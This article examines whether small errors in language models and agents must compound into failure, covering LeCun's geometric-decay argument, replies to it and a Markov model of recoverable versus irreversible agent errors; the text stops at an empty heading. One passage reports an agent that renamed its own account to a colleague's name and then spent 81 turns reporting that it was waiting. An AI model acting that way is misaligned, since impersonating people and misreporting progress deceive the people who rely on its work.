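# Whether self-correction stops small errors from compounding into failure in language models and agents

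## The argument that small errors must add up to failure

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. The model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the new text. Engineers call such a model autoregressive because each token depends on everything before it, including the model's own earlier output. An agent is a language model connected to tools, so some of what it writes triggers actions, such as running a command or sending an email.

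Researchers disagree about whether a small chance of error at each step must add up to near-certain failure over a long output, or whether models notice and repair enough of their mistakes to prevent it. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, made the best-known argument that errors must add up to failure while he was chief AI scientist at Meta.

### LeCun's argument

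LeCun set it out in March 2023, in slides for a debate at New York University on whether language models need sensory grounding, and in a thread of posts about them. A Japanese notes page, *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* ("Autoregressive LLMs are bound to err"), preserves the thread. Picture every possible sequence of tokens as a branching tree, with the acceptable answers forming a smaller tree inside it. Let e be the probability that any given token steps outside the smaller tree. Then an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

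$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

The chance of success decays geometrically because every step multiplies it by the same factor below 1. LeCun granted that training, including training on people's ratings of answers, can make e smaller, but he held that it cannot remove the problem. In his view, a solution would have to make the models non-autoregressive while keeping their fluency.

LeCun repeated the argument in two later lectures, both titled *Objective-Driven AI*. In his slides for a talk at MIT in July 2023, he put the formula under the line "Auto-Regressive LLMs are doomed" and called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)" (LeCun, 2023). He used the same slide at Harvard in March 2024 (LeCun, 2024). Both versions describe the formula as "diverging exponentially", which is imprecise because the text diverges while the probability shrinks toward zero.

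The underlying worry is older than LeCun's formula. During training, a model predicts each token from genuine preceding text, but in use it has to rely on its own output, including any errors. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, and *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces its formal treatment to Yoshua Bengio and colleagues in 2015. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) describes how, after one wrong token, the model conditions everything that follows on a corrupted prefix, and its predictions shift away from the true ones. LeCun's formula doesn't depend on what happens after the first error, because it counts only outputs with no errors.

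Some writers, probably mistakenly, date the formula to LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, which Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, calls the most-cited statement of it. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, wrote up the lectures LeCun gave on the position paper in July 2022. Their section on the limits of current machine learning criticises the need for many labelled examples and trials, the fixed number of computational steps between input and output, the inability to reason or plan, and the reliance on text alone, but it does not include (1-e)^n. *Beyond Exponential Decay* credits the formula to LeCun in 2023, which fits the thread.

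### What the formula gives

A small error rate looks much worse when it compounds over many tokens. If each token has a 1% chance of leaving the set of acceptable answers, a 100-token answer stays acceptable with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. The half-life, the length at which the chance of success falls to one half, is about 69 tokens, roughly a short paragraph. At 1,000 tokens, about one answer in 23,000 is still acceptable. Cutting the error rate to 0.1% raises the half-life to about 693 tokens, which is still only about a page of text.

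The same algebra also runs the other way. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, start from the accuracy of a single step, p = 1-e, and ask how long a task can be before the chance of completing it without a mistake falls to some level s:

$$H = \frac{\ln(s)}{\ln(p)}$$

A step here can be a token, a turn of conversation or an agent's action, as long as p refers to the same unit. Some values, rounded to whole steps:

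| Accuracy per step | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success | Length at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% multiplies the achievable task length, H, by about ten. For small error rates, H is close to ln(1/s)/e, where s is the required success rate and e is the per-step error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Requiring 99% success instead of 50% makes the achievable length about 69 times shorter.

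Sinha and colleagues take this as grounds for optimism, because the length of task a model completes can still grow fast when progress on short tests seems to be slowing. To lift the 50% horizon from one step to two, four and then eight, accuracy per step has to rise from 50% to 71%, 84% and 92%, so each doubling requires a smaller improvement than the one before.

LeCun holds the error rate e fixed and lets the length n grow, so success goes to zero. Sinha and colleagues use consistent algebra but hold the success rate fixed and let e fall. If developers cut the error rate in proportion as tasks get longer, so that e = k/n for some constant k, the success rate settles near exp(-k), which is about 90% for k = 0.1. Even if all its assumptions hold, the formula therefore supports a weaker conclusion than "doomed". At any fixed error rate, failure becomes more likely than success beyond some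 length, but the formula does not require the error rate to stay fixed as tasks get longer.

### Which assumption carries the conclusion

The formula assumes that the error rate is constant, that errors are independent, and that there is no recovery, so output that has gone wrong stays wrong. LeCun states none of these assumptions on his 2023 slide, though Sinha and colleagues and Miranda both spell them out. Critics disputed them early on, for instance in *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*. The argument depends on some of these assumptions much more than on others.

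To see this it helps to have the idea of a hazard rate, the chance of failing at the next step given no failure so far. Write h₁ for the hazard at the first step, h₂ for the second, and so on. The chance of getting through n steps without failure is then

$$(1-h_1)(1-h_2)\cdots(1-h_n)$$

This holds for any process by the definition of conditional probability, so multiplying the terms doesn't require independence. LeCun's formula is the special case where every hazard equals e.

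Independence does matter when someone plugs a measured average error rate into the formula. Suppose a tenth of a model's answers have 10% of their tokens wrong, and the rest have no errors. The average error rate is 1%, so the formula predicts that 37% of 100-token answers will be error-free. The true figure is about 90%, because the errors are concentrated in a few answers.

The assumption of a constant hazard mostly affects how fast the chance of survival declines. If the hazard varies but never drops below some positive floor, survival still falls to zero at least geometrically. If the hazard keeps shrinking, survival may not fall to zero. For example, with a hazard of 1/(t+1)² at step t, the chance of having survived never falls below one half. In actual models, the hazard can rise. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with numbers, named one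 word per turn, and asked for a running total. The models had to answer directly, and all but the smallest got the first step right almost every time. But accuracy on individual turns fell as the task went on, and even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, had less than an even chance of making no errors by turn 15. Part of the cause was self-conditioning, the tendency of a model to make more mistakes when its context already contains its own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues did not find this effect in models that reason at length before answering.

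The step from "an error will occur" to "the answer will be wrong" assumes that the model never recovers from an error. If it can recover, the product above still gives the chance of an output with no errors, but hardly anyone needs that. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023), which LeCun cites on his own slide, proves that if a model errs with probability ε at each step and recovers from a mistake with probability at most c, the long-run upper limit on its chance of success is c/(c+ε) instead of zero. With both at 1%, the limit is 50%. Dziri and colleagues thought c would be tiny in the arithmetic and puzzle tasks they studied, but they were considering only lucky recoveries, in which a wrong input happens to yield the right value. For a model that rereads its work and notices the mistake, c could be much larger.

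LeCun's wording makes this assumption easy to miss, because a token that "exits the tree" sounds like any wrong token. But if a reader accepts the answer "17 times 24 is 418; no, 408", the sequence never left the tree, even though 418 is wrong. So e can be read in two ways. It could be the rate of wrong tokens, which can be measured, but then the claim that no answer recovers is empirical and needs evidence. Or it could be the rate of tokens after which no acceptable continuation exists. Recovery is then impossible by definition, but e may be far lower than the rate of visible slips. If a reader is lenient enough to accept nearly any opening followed by a proper correction, hardly any single token is fatal, and the outcome depends on whether the model actually corrects itself. The argument requires errors to be both as frequent as wrong tokens and impossible to recover from, which can't be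 assumed without further evidence.

### What LeCun has said since

LeCun has added a caveat without withdrawing the conclusion. On Lex Fridman's podcast in March 2024, he called the independence of errors "a very strong assumption", according to the extracts in *Highlights from Lex Fridman’s interview of Yann LeCun*. He said the practical remedy is to fine-tune the model on the questions people commonly ask. He roughly guessed that this might cover 80% of them, with an enormous set of other prompts left over.

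By 2025, LeCun's slide included the caveat "assuming independence of errors." The developer MCnad, in *Are LLMs Really Doomed?*, quotes those words from LeCun's keynote at the AI Action Summit and argues that the reasoning went wrong at this assumption. The trade publication PPC Land reports the same words from a seminar at New York University on September 10, 2025, where LeCun still described the models as doomed and the problem as unfixable without a major redesign. If the analysis above is right, the caveat covers the less important assumption. Even if errors depend on one another, a long output will almost surely contain one, provided the hazard stays above some floor. The slide does not address the separate question of whether that one error ruins the answer.

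In 2026 LeCun shifted his emphasis away from this argument. He now chairs AMI Labs, a startup that builds world models, which he described in an April talk as systems that predict the next state of the world from its current state and an imagined action (Brown University, 2026). He is still as critical of language models as before, and *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he called them a dead end in July. But when James Manyika of Google asked him about their limitations in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), the three he named did not include compounding error. They were the impossibility of predicting raw sensory data in every detail, the lack of a world model to plan with, and the fact that there are always more questions that training has not covered.

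In the same conversation he said that systems which generate many candidate answers and use a second network to pick the best are "no longer pure LLMs". That makes his claim much narrower. The formula describes a model that samples one answer straight through with nothing checking it, not an agent that runs its own code, reads the error message and tries again.

Errors still compound, including in world models. According to *反对Agent，反对RSI，杨立昆新模型反对当下一切AI叙事* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网 on the paper presenting LeCun's H-JEPA design, a single-level world model has to work through many fine-grained steps on a long task, and its prediction errors accumulate. To address this, H-JEPA stacks several levels, with the higher ones predicting further ahead in less detail. The difficulty therefore comes from chaining many imperfect predictions, whether or not they are tokens.

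### Mistakes that can be repaired and mistakes that cannot

The assumption that an agent cannot recover from an error is more reasonable for some errors than for others. Suppose an agent asked to book a flight for the 14th searches for the 4th, notices the wrong date on the results page before paying, and searches again. This was a recoverable mistake, a wrong step that leaves the task achievable and breaks no requirement for good. A recoverable mistake can still go uncorrected, as it would if the agent missed the wrong date and bought the ticket. Now suppose an agent emailing each employee a salary letter attaches the whole company's payroll to one of the emails, and the recipient opens the file. The agent can apologise, send the right letter and ask the recipient to delete the file, but the salaries are no longer confidential. This is an irreversible violation, an event that breaks a requirement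 in a way no later action can repair.

Only some tests detect the difference. An endpoint measure scores only the final state, so the payroll agent passes if the criterion is that every employee ended up with the right letter. The same run fails under a path measure, which scores every step, if the criterion is that the agent never disclosed confidential data. LeCun's formula is a path measure because it gives the chance that no token anywhere is wrong, whereas most people judge an answer by its conclusion.

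Endpoint and strict path measures can differ widely. In one of Dziri and colleagues' tests, on multiplying four-digit by two-digit numbers, 82.3% of the correct final answers had at least one error in the working. An endpoint measure counts all of those answers as successes, while a strict path measure counts them as failures. A correct final answer also doesn't prove that the model repaired its errors. Dziri and colleagues suspected that the models had memorised many of the products and reached the correct answers despite their working.

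For irreversible violations, the assumption of no recovery is true by definition. The chance of completing n actions without a violation is exactly the product of the (1-h) terms, where h is now the hazard of a violation at each action. An agent can still lower that hazard by checking its work before it acts, for example by catching a wrong attachment before it sends an email. Once the email is sent, self-correction may still rescue the task, but it can't undo the violation.

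## Replies to the argument at the level of single tokens

Most replies to LeCun's argument concern text, where a mistake does no lasting harm and the model can always write more. They challenge different assumptions, and several prove less than intended.

### Step-by-step reasoning

An early exchange took place in 2023 on LessWrong, an online forum read by many people who work on AI. The post *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"* quotes a summary of LeCun's case by a commenter called Razied. The summary is a better argument than the formula alone because it uses exposure bias to explain how one mistake leads to more. Razied's example was chess commentary in which ChatGPT announces a capture of the queen that never happened. Chess books don't make that kind of mistake, so the model has few examples to learn from, and it continues as if the queen were gone. Razied thought fixing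 this would take an enormous collection of models' own mistakes with the right continuations, and doubted that anyone could ever assemble it.

The post's author answered that training might only need to cover small deviations, because a model that corrects those never reaches the large ones. The author fairly described this reply as hand-waving. But developers have since partly made up for the missing dataset with reinforcement learning, in which a model trains on its own attempts and receives a score for the result. The training therefore includes the model's own mistakes without anyone having to write out the corrections.

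In the comments, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern called LeCun "trivially wrong", arguing that "inner monologue works". Inner monologue means letting a model reason in writing before it answers. The model can write down a wrong answer, revise it and end with the right one, so the chance of error doesn't always rise as the text gets longer.

This counterexample refutes the claim that no answer ever recovers. It doesn't refute (1-e)^n read literally, since the chance that a text has no errors can only fall as the text grows. It also doesn't show how often answers recover. Written reasoning improves answers, but that alone doesn't show that models correct mistakes. Suppose a model solves a problem 60% of the time in one step, but can split it into ten steps and get each one right 99% of the time. The ten-step answer is right about 90% of the time, although it is longer and no step corrects another.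 Evidence of correction has to come from cases where a mistake appears in the text and the model then corrects it.

Razied replied that a second claim survives: long stretches of model-written text become wildly improbable as human text. Call the distribution of human text p and the model's distribution q. A typical human text of n tokens has probability of about exp(-nH(p)), where H is the entropy, or average unpredictability per token. For text that the model writes, the probability under p is typically about exp(-n[D(q‖p) + H(q)]), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two distributions differ. The ratio between the two shrinks like exp(-nτ), with

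$$\tau = D(q\|p) + H(q) - H(p)$$

A model that always picks the likeliest token writes text that is more probable than typical human text, because people often choose less likely words. So τ is not always positive, although Razied argued that it is. Such text is still unusual, so the worry about unfamiliar text remains. The post's author had a better answer, which was that exponential gaps like this appear between almost any two sources of text, and that improbable text needn't be wrong. For example, one novelist's books are exponentially improbable under a perfect model of another novelist. The test should be whether each next step makes sense given the text so far.

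Razied also reran the chess test with GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. It played legal moves for much longer than GPT-3.5 had, but after White's 25th move, all three replies it listed were illegal. It chose one and, in the legality check that the prompt required, wrongly approved it. A written check can therefore fail in the same way as the move it is checking. Even so, the exchange left Razied less convinced that language models were doomed.

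### Dependent errors

Another common reply is that errors are not independent. This is true, but it doesn't settle the matter, because dependence can make success either more or less likely. Suppose a run has ten steps and each step is wrong 10% of the time on average. If the errors are independent, about 35% of runs are flawless. If every run is either all right or all wrong, 90% are flawless. If every run contains exactly one error, at a random step, none are flawless. In general, with n steps and an average error rate of e at each, the flawless share can lie anywhere between 1-ne (or zero, if that is negative) and 1-e.

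If one error makes later errors more likely, and e is the average error rate over all steps, more runs are flawless than LeCun's formula predicts by assuming independence. This is because more of the errors fall in runs that have already failed. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026), which applies the formula to puzzles such as River Crossing, instead treats independence as giving an upper bound on success, because an error at one step makes the next step harder. That reasoning is mistaken for flawless runs, since nothing after the first error can change the chance of having none.

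Errors that make further errors more likely lower the success rate when a task tolerates a few errors. Suppose a run passes if it has at most one error in ten steps. With independent errors at a 10% rate, about 74% of runs pass. If the rate jumps to 50% after the first error, only 44% pass. In both cases, 35% of runs have no errors. Self-conditioning is this kind of dependence between errors, so it matters most on tasks where recovery is possible.

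### The two-rate model

Mikhail Arbuzov and colleagues, in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, reject the assumption that every token carries the same risk. They divide an output of n tokens into k key tokens and n-k others. Key tokens include factual claims, logical operators and changes of topic, where getting it right depends on distant context or general knowledge. Grammar and nearby words largely settle the rest. Each group has its own error rate:

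$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^{k}\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}$$

If 90 of 1,000 tokens are key, and a model has a 1% error rate on those and none on the others, its chance of success is 0.99^90, or about 40%. If all 1,000 tokens had a 1% error rate, the chance would be about 0.004%.

Nearly all of the improvement in this comparison comes from assuming fewer errors, not from concentrating them on key tokens. The two-rate example has 0.9 expected errors, while the uniform one has ten. If the 0.9 expected errors are spread evenly over all 1,000 tokens, the uniform formula still gives a 41% chance of success. If ten expected errors all fall on the 90 key tokens, e_key rises to 11% and the chance of success drops to about 0.0025%, slightly worse than in the uniform model.

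Arbuzov and colleagues may still be right that most wrong tokens are harmless, since a clumsy synonym rarely ruins an answer. But success then depends on the rate of harmful errors, and even a low rate on ordinary tokens matters because there are so many of them. In the example, a 0.1% rate of harmful errors on the other 910 tokens would cut success from 40% to 16%.

What happens at greater lengths depends on how k grows. If key tokens make up a fixed share c of the text, then k = cn and, leaving out errors on the other tokens, success is

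$$\left[(1-e_{\text{key}})^{c}\right]^{n}$$

The decay is still exponential, but slower. If 9% of tokens are key tokens and their error rate is 1%, the half-life rises from 69 tokens to about 766. To avoid exponential decay, the number of key tokens, k, must grow more slowly than the total number of tokens, n. Arbuzov and colleagues consider three ways this might happen. The table starts each case from 90 key tokens in 1,000, again with a 1% error rate on key tokens and none elsewhere.

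| How the number of key tokens grows | Success at 1,000 tokens | At 10,000 tokens | At 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 40% | 0.01% | effectively zero |
| With the square root of length | 40% | 5.7% | 0.01% |
| With the logarithm of length | 40% | 30% | 22% |
| Stops at 90 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The bottom row also requires the error rate on ordinary tokens to approach zero quickly. If the rate is 1/t at each token t from the second on, it approaches zero, but the chance of producing n tokens without an error still falls as 1/n.

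Nobody has measured which row is right. Arbuzov and colleagues present slower growth as a hypothesis, and acknowledge that no single benchmark has yet provided k and both error rates. Their figure of 5 to 10% comes from other studies. In one, about 9% of tokens in natural text depended noticeably on distant context. In another, altering a carefully chosen 5 to 10% of tokens was enough to change a model's decision. Both figures are shares of the text, and if the share stays the same as the text gets longer, the top row of the table is right. Arbuzov and colleagues also list a "small and stable" k/n among their framework's predictions, which is hard to reconcile with slower growth.

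These studies also don't show which errors cause failure. Writing 54 for 7 times 8 involves no distant context, but it can make the result of a calculation wrong.

They also describe a way to recover from errors, which is to take the most common answer from several samples. This can remove errors when the samples go wrong in different places, and they cite a gain of 17.9 percentage points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Voting doesn't help when every sample lacks the same fact. Their formula also overstates the gain. For m independent samples, each with error rate e, it gives a combined error rate of e^m, which is the chance that all of them are wrong. With three samples and a 10% error rate, that is 0.1%, but a majority vote can fail when only two are wrong, so the true rate can be as high as 2.8%.

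### Faults learned in training

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) explains why the chain rule of probability, which defenders of language models sometimes cite, doesn't answer LeCun's argument. Under this rule, the probability of any sequence equals the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it. So for any source of text, including a person who plans carefully, some next-token predictor reproduces that source exactly. But that doesn't mean training will find that predictor, and LeCun's worry is about predictors that are slightly imperfect.

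They also argue that LeCun's side has missed a deeper problem, which is that a model may never learn a good plan at all. LeCun's formula describes errors that snowball during generation, and it assumes that the model is nearly always right about the next token when the text so far is correct. Such a model may have learned a good plan and slipped while carrying it out, so a program wrapped around it could check the output, back up and try again. Retrying is less promising if the model never learned the plan.

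To show that this can happen, Bachmann and Nagarajan built a simple puzzle. Several paths of equal length lead out from a starting node, and the goal is at the end of one of them. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections, along with the start and the goal, and has to write out the path between them. The puzzle needs no planning if it is solved backwards from the goal, because only one route leads back to the start. They trained several models, including GPT-2 Large, on 200,000 examples until the models fitted the training data. On new puzzles of the same shape, the models did no better than picking a path at random, so with five paths they were right about a fifth of the time.

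The trouble came from teacher forcing, the usual training method, in which the model predicts each token from the correct earlier ones. Once the model can see the first node on the correct path, it can find each later node by looking it up in the list. It learns the lookup, so only predicting the first node trains it to plan, and that was not enough. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a random first node, the models nearly always followed that path to its end, whether or not it led to the goal. When they trained the models to write the path backwards from the goal, performance improved greatly.

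In this puzzle, the model goes wrong at the first choice, and every later step looks locally correct. Bachmann and Nagarajan conclude that no wrapper could make such a model succeed. That is too strong for their puzzle. With five paths, a program that compares the end of the path with the goal and resamples on a mismatch would need about five tries. But if a task required ten such choices in a row and could only be checked at the end, the same program would need nearly ten million tries. The models were small by current standards, and Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest training on written reasoning as a remedy. A model that first works backwards from the goal in its notes can then write the path forwards.

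### A more general version of LeCun's argument

The best case for LeCun's conclusion is a theorem that Subhabrata Majumdar published in July 2026 in *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. Majumdar measures the distance between a model's output and a reference answer, and counts the output as acceptable if the distance stays within some tolerance. The distance can ignore paraphrases. Errors can depend on one another, and the error rate can change from token to token. The theorem only needs a floor: as long as the output is still acceptable, each new token must have at least a probability ε of breaking the tolerance on its own. The chance that an output of L tokens is acceptable is then at most

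$$e^{-\varepsilon L}$$

With ε at 1% and 1,000 tokens, that is about 0.0045%, almost the same as LeCun's figure. (Majumdar also states a tighter bound that counts accumulated drift, but its exponent is εL in the theorem and only εL/2 in the proof. The plain bound holds either way.) The objections that errors are dependent and that many wrong tokens are harmless synonyms do not answer this.

The theorem also needs an assumption that Majumdar calls monotonicity. Under this assumption, extending the output and the reference never brings them closer, so an error "is not undone by later tokens". The proof first derives from this that the distance between them never decreases. An output that is acceptable at the end must therefore have been acceptable at every earlier point, which makes the endpoint measure and the path measure equivalent. Majumdar thus states the assumption LeCun left unstated,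 that there is no recovery, but the proof gives no reason to think it is true of actual models.

One of Majumdar's own examples contradicts the assumption that the distance cannot shrink. For code, he suggests using the number of failed tests as the distance, but that number goes down when a model finds and fixes a bug in its program.

Majumdar does offer a reading on which the assumption is safe. If distance is based on meaning, drift begins only once the model has committed to a meaning from which it can no longer reach the target. Only fatal tokens then count, as in the stricter reading of LeCun's e. But Majumdar neither measures the rate of these tokens nor gives a reason why it should stay above a fixed floor in long outputs. Majumdar's two numerical illustrations concern where benchmark scores level off and how strongly tokens in reference texts depend on one another, so they don't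 show how often fatal tokens occur in long outputs.

Later in the paper, Majumdar reintroduces recovery through a perfect verifier that inspects the text so far and replaces it when it has gone wrong. Majumdar proves that this reduces the extra risk from accumulated drift. If the verifier can replace text that is already out of tolerance, the distance can also fall, and the bound of e^(-εL) no longer applies. Majumdar expects such checks to work well for code, where most constraints are local, and poorly for poetry, where the fit of a line depends on lines that haven't been written yet. That seems right for a checker that sees only the poem so far, but a poet with a finished draft can go back and revise earlier lines.

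A more recent paper, *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026), also gets growing errors by assumption. It measures error only where the text contains a claim that someone could evaluate, which is sensible because half a sentence is neither right nor wrong. It then assumes a drift in the error from one claim to the next, which produces the growth, and leaves estimating that drift for particular models to future work.

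### Letting a model replace its tokens

In ordinary generation, a language model cannot change a token after sampling it. *Corrector Sampling in Language Models* (Gat, Shaul and colleagues, 2025) describes a method, developed at Meta, that allows such changes. The model first samples two tokens in the usual way. It then resamples the first based on the second, resamples the second based on the new first, and can repeat the cycle. A token is easier to predict when the next one is known, so the resampled pair should contain fewer errors.

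To teach a model to do this, the researchers moved a few tokens out of order in some of the training texts, so that the model sometimes had to fill in a token after seeing the one that follows it. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 900 billion tokens in the standard way, then on another 100 billion with the new method. For comparison, they trained the same model on the same trillion tokens in the standard way throughout. The scores below are the percentages of problems solved on coding tests and on GSM8K, an arithmetic test.

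| Test | Standard model | New training, no redrawing | Best score with redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ (Python) | 25.6 | 27.4 | 28.6 |
| MBPP (Python) | 39.0 | 39.6 | 40.6 |
| GSM8K | 35.2 | 35.5 | 37.5 |
| Java | 37.9 | 38.3 | 41.1 |
| C++ | 28.5 | 31.0 | 31.0 |
| PHP | 28.5 | 26.1 | 26.7 |

Much of the improvement comes from the new training rather than from redrawing. The training accounts for all of the gain on C++ and more than half on HumanEval+, where the remaining 1.2 points amount to two problems out of 164. Redrawing helped most on Java and GSM8K, but a second full pass brought the Java score back down to 37.9. On held-out web text, the probability that the model assigned to wrong tokens fell from 34% to 30% after one pass and then stayed there.

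So token-level repair is possible and helps a little, but it catches only errors that the next token reveals. Gat and colleagues saw no practical benefit from widening the window to three tokens, and a window of that size can't fix a calculation that went wrong a paragraph earlier.

*Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works on longer stretches of text. It divides the model's reasoning into segments and measures how uncertain the model was while writing each one. If the uncertainty is above a threshold, the segment is erased and the model writes it again. With the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B, average accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, was 57.5%, against 53.8% for the best of the other training methods tested, which is a useful but modest gain. Because the method uses uncertainty as a stand-in for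 error, it doesn't correct mistakes that the model makes confidently.

### Miranda's proposed test

In May 2026 Miranda proposed settling the question by having a language model write proofs in Lean, a programming language whose checker accepts only valid proofs, and plotting its success rate against proof length. The plot would show whether the results are fitted best by (1-e)^n, by a model in which a run can go wrong and recover, or by a flat line that ignores length. If the model with recovery fits best, Miranda argues, the comparison that matters is between language models with and without a verifier, and the case for abandoning autoregressive models is weaker.

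Neither the post nor its draft follow-up from June, *Why Energy-Based Models?* (Miranda, 2026), contains results. The follow-up repeats that a model with recovery "can fit reality far better" than the geometric one, but it also adds a rival explanation for why language models work in practice. Miranda guesses that the leading labs have used data, computing power and further training to lower the error rate e until most tasks are shorter than about 1/e tokens. If so, long runs could succeed without any recovery.

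The proposed curves may not be able to tell these explanations apart. Suppose a run goes wrong with probability 1% at each step and, once wrong, recovers with probability 1% at each step. After 20 steps it is in a sound state 83% of the time, against 82% without recovery, so short proofs would show almost nothing. After 200 steps the figures are 51% and 13%, which looks decisive. But now suppose that there is no recovery, that half the problems never cause an error, and that the other half carry a 2% risk of a fatal error at every step. The success rate after n steps is

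$$0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.98^{n}$$

which is exactly the curve for the model with recovery. A success rate that levels off could therefore mean that models repair their mistakes, or only that some problems are easy. To find out which, researchers have to look inside individual runs, find the mistakes and see what happened next. Lean would make this fairly easy, because it can check a proof step by step.

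## A model with recoverable mistakes and irreversible failure

Miranda's chain has two states, one for a run that is going well and one for a run that has gone wrong, and a run can always return from the second to the first. That suits a Lean proof, where a bad step wastes only time, but not an agent that can email the payroll to the wrong person. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, add a third state that a run can never leave. Their model is small enough to solve by hand, and the solution shows fairly exactly how much recovery can help.

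### The three states

A step here is one action by an agent. After each step, the run is clean if nothing is wrong, contaminated if it contains an error that the agent can still repair, and failed if it contains an error that the agent can no longer repair.

Wang and colleagues describe an actual contaminated run in a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner on the company chat where to find a code repository. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It could have searched the user directory for the real Alex Turner on any of those turns.

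The model is a Markov chain, meaning the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. The matrix below gives these probabilities, with a row for each current state and a column for each next state.

$$K=\begin{array}{c|ccc} & \text{clean} & \text{contaminated} & \text{failed}\\ \hline \text{clean} & 1-q & q & 0\\ \text{contaminated} & r & 1-r-b & b\\ \text{failed} & 0 & 0 & 1\end{array}$$

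At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability q and otherwise stays clean. It cannot fail in a single step, so the first row ends in zero. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability r (the recovery rate per step), fails with probability b, and otherwise stays contaminated. A failed run stays failed, as the last row shows. For a run that starts clean, the first row of K^N gives the chance of each state after N steps.

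Wang and colleagues set q to 3% and b to 5% as illustrative values, not measurements. After 100 steps without recovery, 11% of runs have avoided failure and 4.8% are clean. The 4.8% is 0.97^100, which is LeCun's formula with q as the error rate. With r at 25%, 64% of runs have avoided failure after 100 steps and 58% are clean.

That is a large improvement, but survival with r at 25% still falls to about 1% over 1,000 steps. The table uses the same q and b throughout.

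| Recovery rate per step | Errors repaired before they become permanent | Survival over 100 steps | Survival over 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 11% | effectively zero |
| 10% | 67% | 44% | 0.02% |
| 25% | 83% | 64% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 91% | 77% | 7.5% |
| 95% | 95% | 87% | 23% |

An agent that repairs five out of six errors still almost always fails over 1,000 steps, because it makes so many errors that one eventually becomes permanent.

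### The long-run hazard

Every contaminated spell ends in either repair or failure, and it ends in failure with probability b/(r+b), which is one in six when r is 25%. A clean run enters such a spell with probability q at each step. Once a run has been going for a while, its hazard rate is therefore roughly

$$h \approx \frac{qb}{r+b}$$

or 0.5% per step. The exact hazard is zero at the first step, since a clean run needs two steps to fail, and then climbs to the smaller root of

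$$h^2-(q+r+b)\,h+qb=0$$

which is 0.46%. The approximation is slightly high because it ignores the time that runs spend contaminated, when they cannot enter a new spell.

From then on, each step multiplies survival by 1-h, so survival still decays geometrically, with h in place of LeCun's e. A 25% recovery rate lowers the long-run hazard from 3% to 0.46%, so survival halves about every 150 steps instead of every 23.

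There is also a limit to how much recovery can reduce the exponent. A contaminated spell lasts at least one step, and that step carries the risk b, so the hazard can't fall much below qb however fast the repairs are. In the table's last row, every error is either repaired or permanent one step after it appears, and three runs in four still fail within 1,000 steps. To lower the hazard further, the agent has to make fewer errors or make contaminated steps less dangerous, for example by working on a copy of the files.

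Real tasks also end, and a finished run is no longer at risk. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) fits chains to records of agent runs with two states that a run never leaves, one for completing the task and one for fatal failure. Completion is easy to add to the three-state model. If a clean run finishes with probability d at each step, its chance of finishing before it fails is

$$\frac{d}{d+\dfrac{qb}{r+b}}$$

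When d, the rate at which the agent finishes, is 1%, a recovery rate of 25% lets the agent succeed 67% of the time, compared with 25% without recovery. For a slower task, with d at 0.1%, it succeeds 17% of the time with recovery and 3% without. The chance of success depends on how the hazard of irreversible failure compares with the rate at which the agent finishes.

### When no mistake is permanent

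Now set b to zero, so that nothing the agent does is irreversible. Survival is then certain, and the chance of being clean after n steps is

$$\frac{r}{q+r}+\frac{q}{q+r}\,(1-q-r)^n$$

The second term soon vanishes. With q at 3% and r at 25%, the chance of being clean settles at about 89% within about ten steps, so a run of a million steps is as likely to be clean at its end as a run of 100. The reply to LeCun fully succeeds in this case. The limit has the same form as the one Dziri and colleagues proved. Miranda writes that "recovery changes the exponent", which is right when b is above zero but not when b is zero, because the chance of being clean then levels off instead of decaying exponentially toward zero.

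An agent can beat 89% if it can tell when its work is clean, because it can then stop as soon as it reaches a clean state, such as a program that passes all its tests.

An experiment with simulated robots comes close to changing only b. In *REVERSAL-BENCH*, Shaik and Venkataraman (2026) trained a robot arm to move objects around a table, with nobody to replace any that fell off. As they moved the targets closer to the edge, the share of test runs that ended with the object out of reach rose from 10% to 95%. They then added a shelf just below the edge, within the arm's reach. Objects left the table as often as before, but the arm never lost one for good. This result is nearly true by definition, because the shelf catches whatever falls. Still, the comparison shows that the losses came from the arm's inability to recover fallen objects, not from clumsier pushing near the edge.

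### Recovery rates that are not constant

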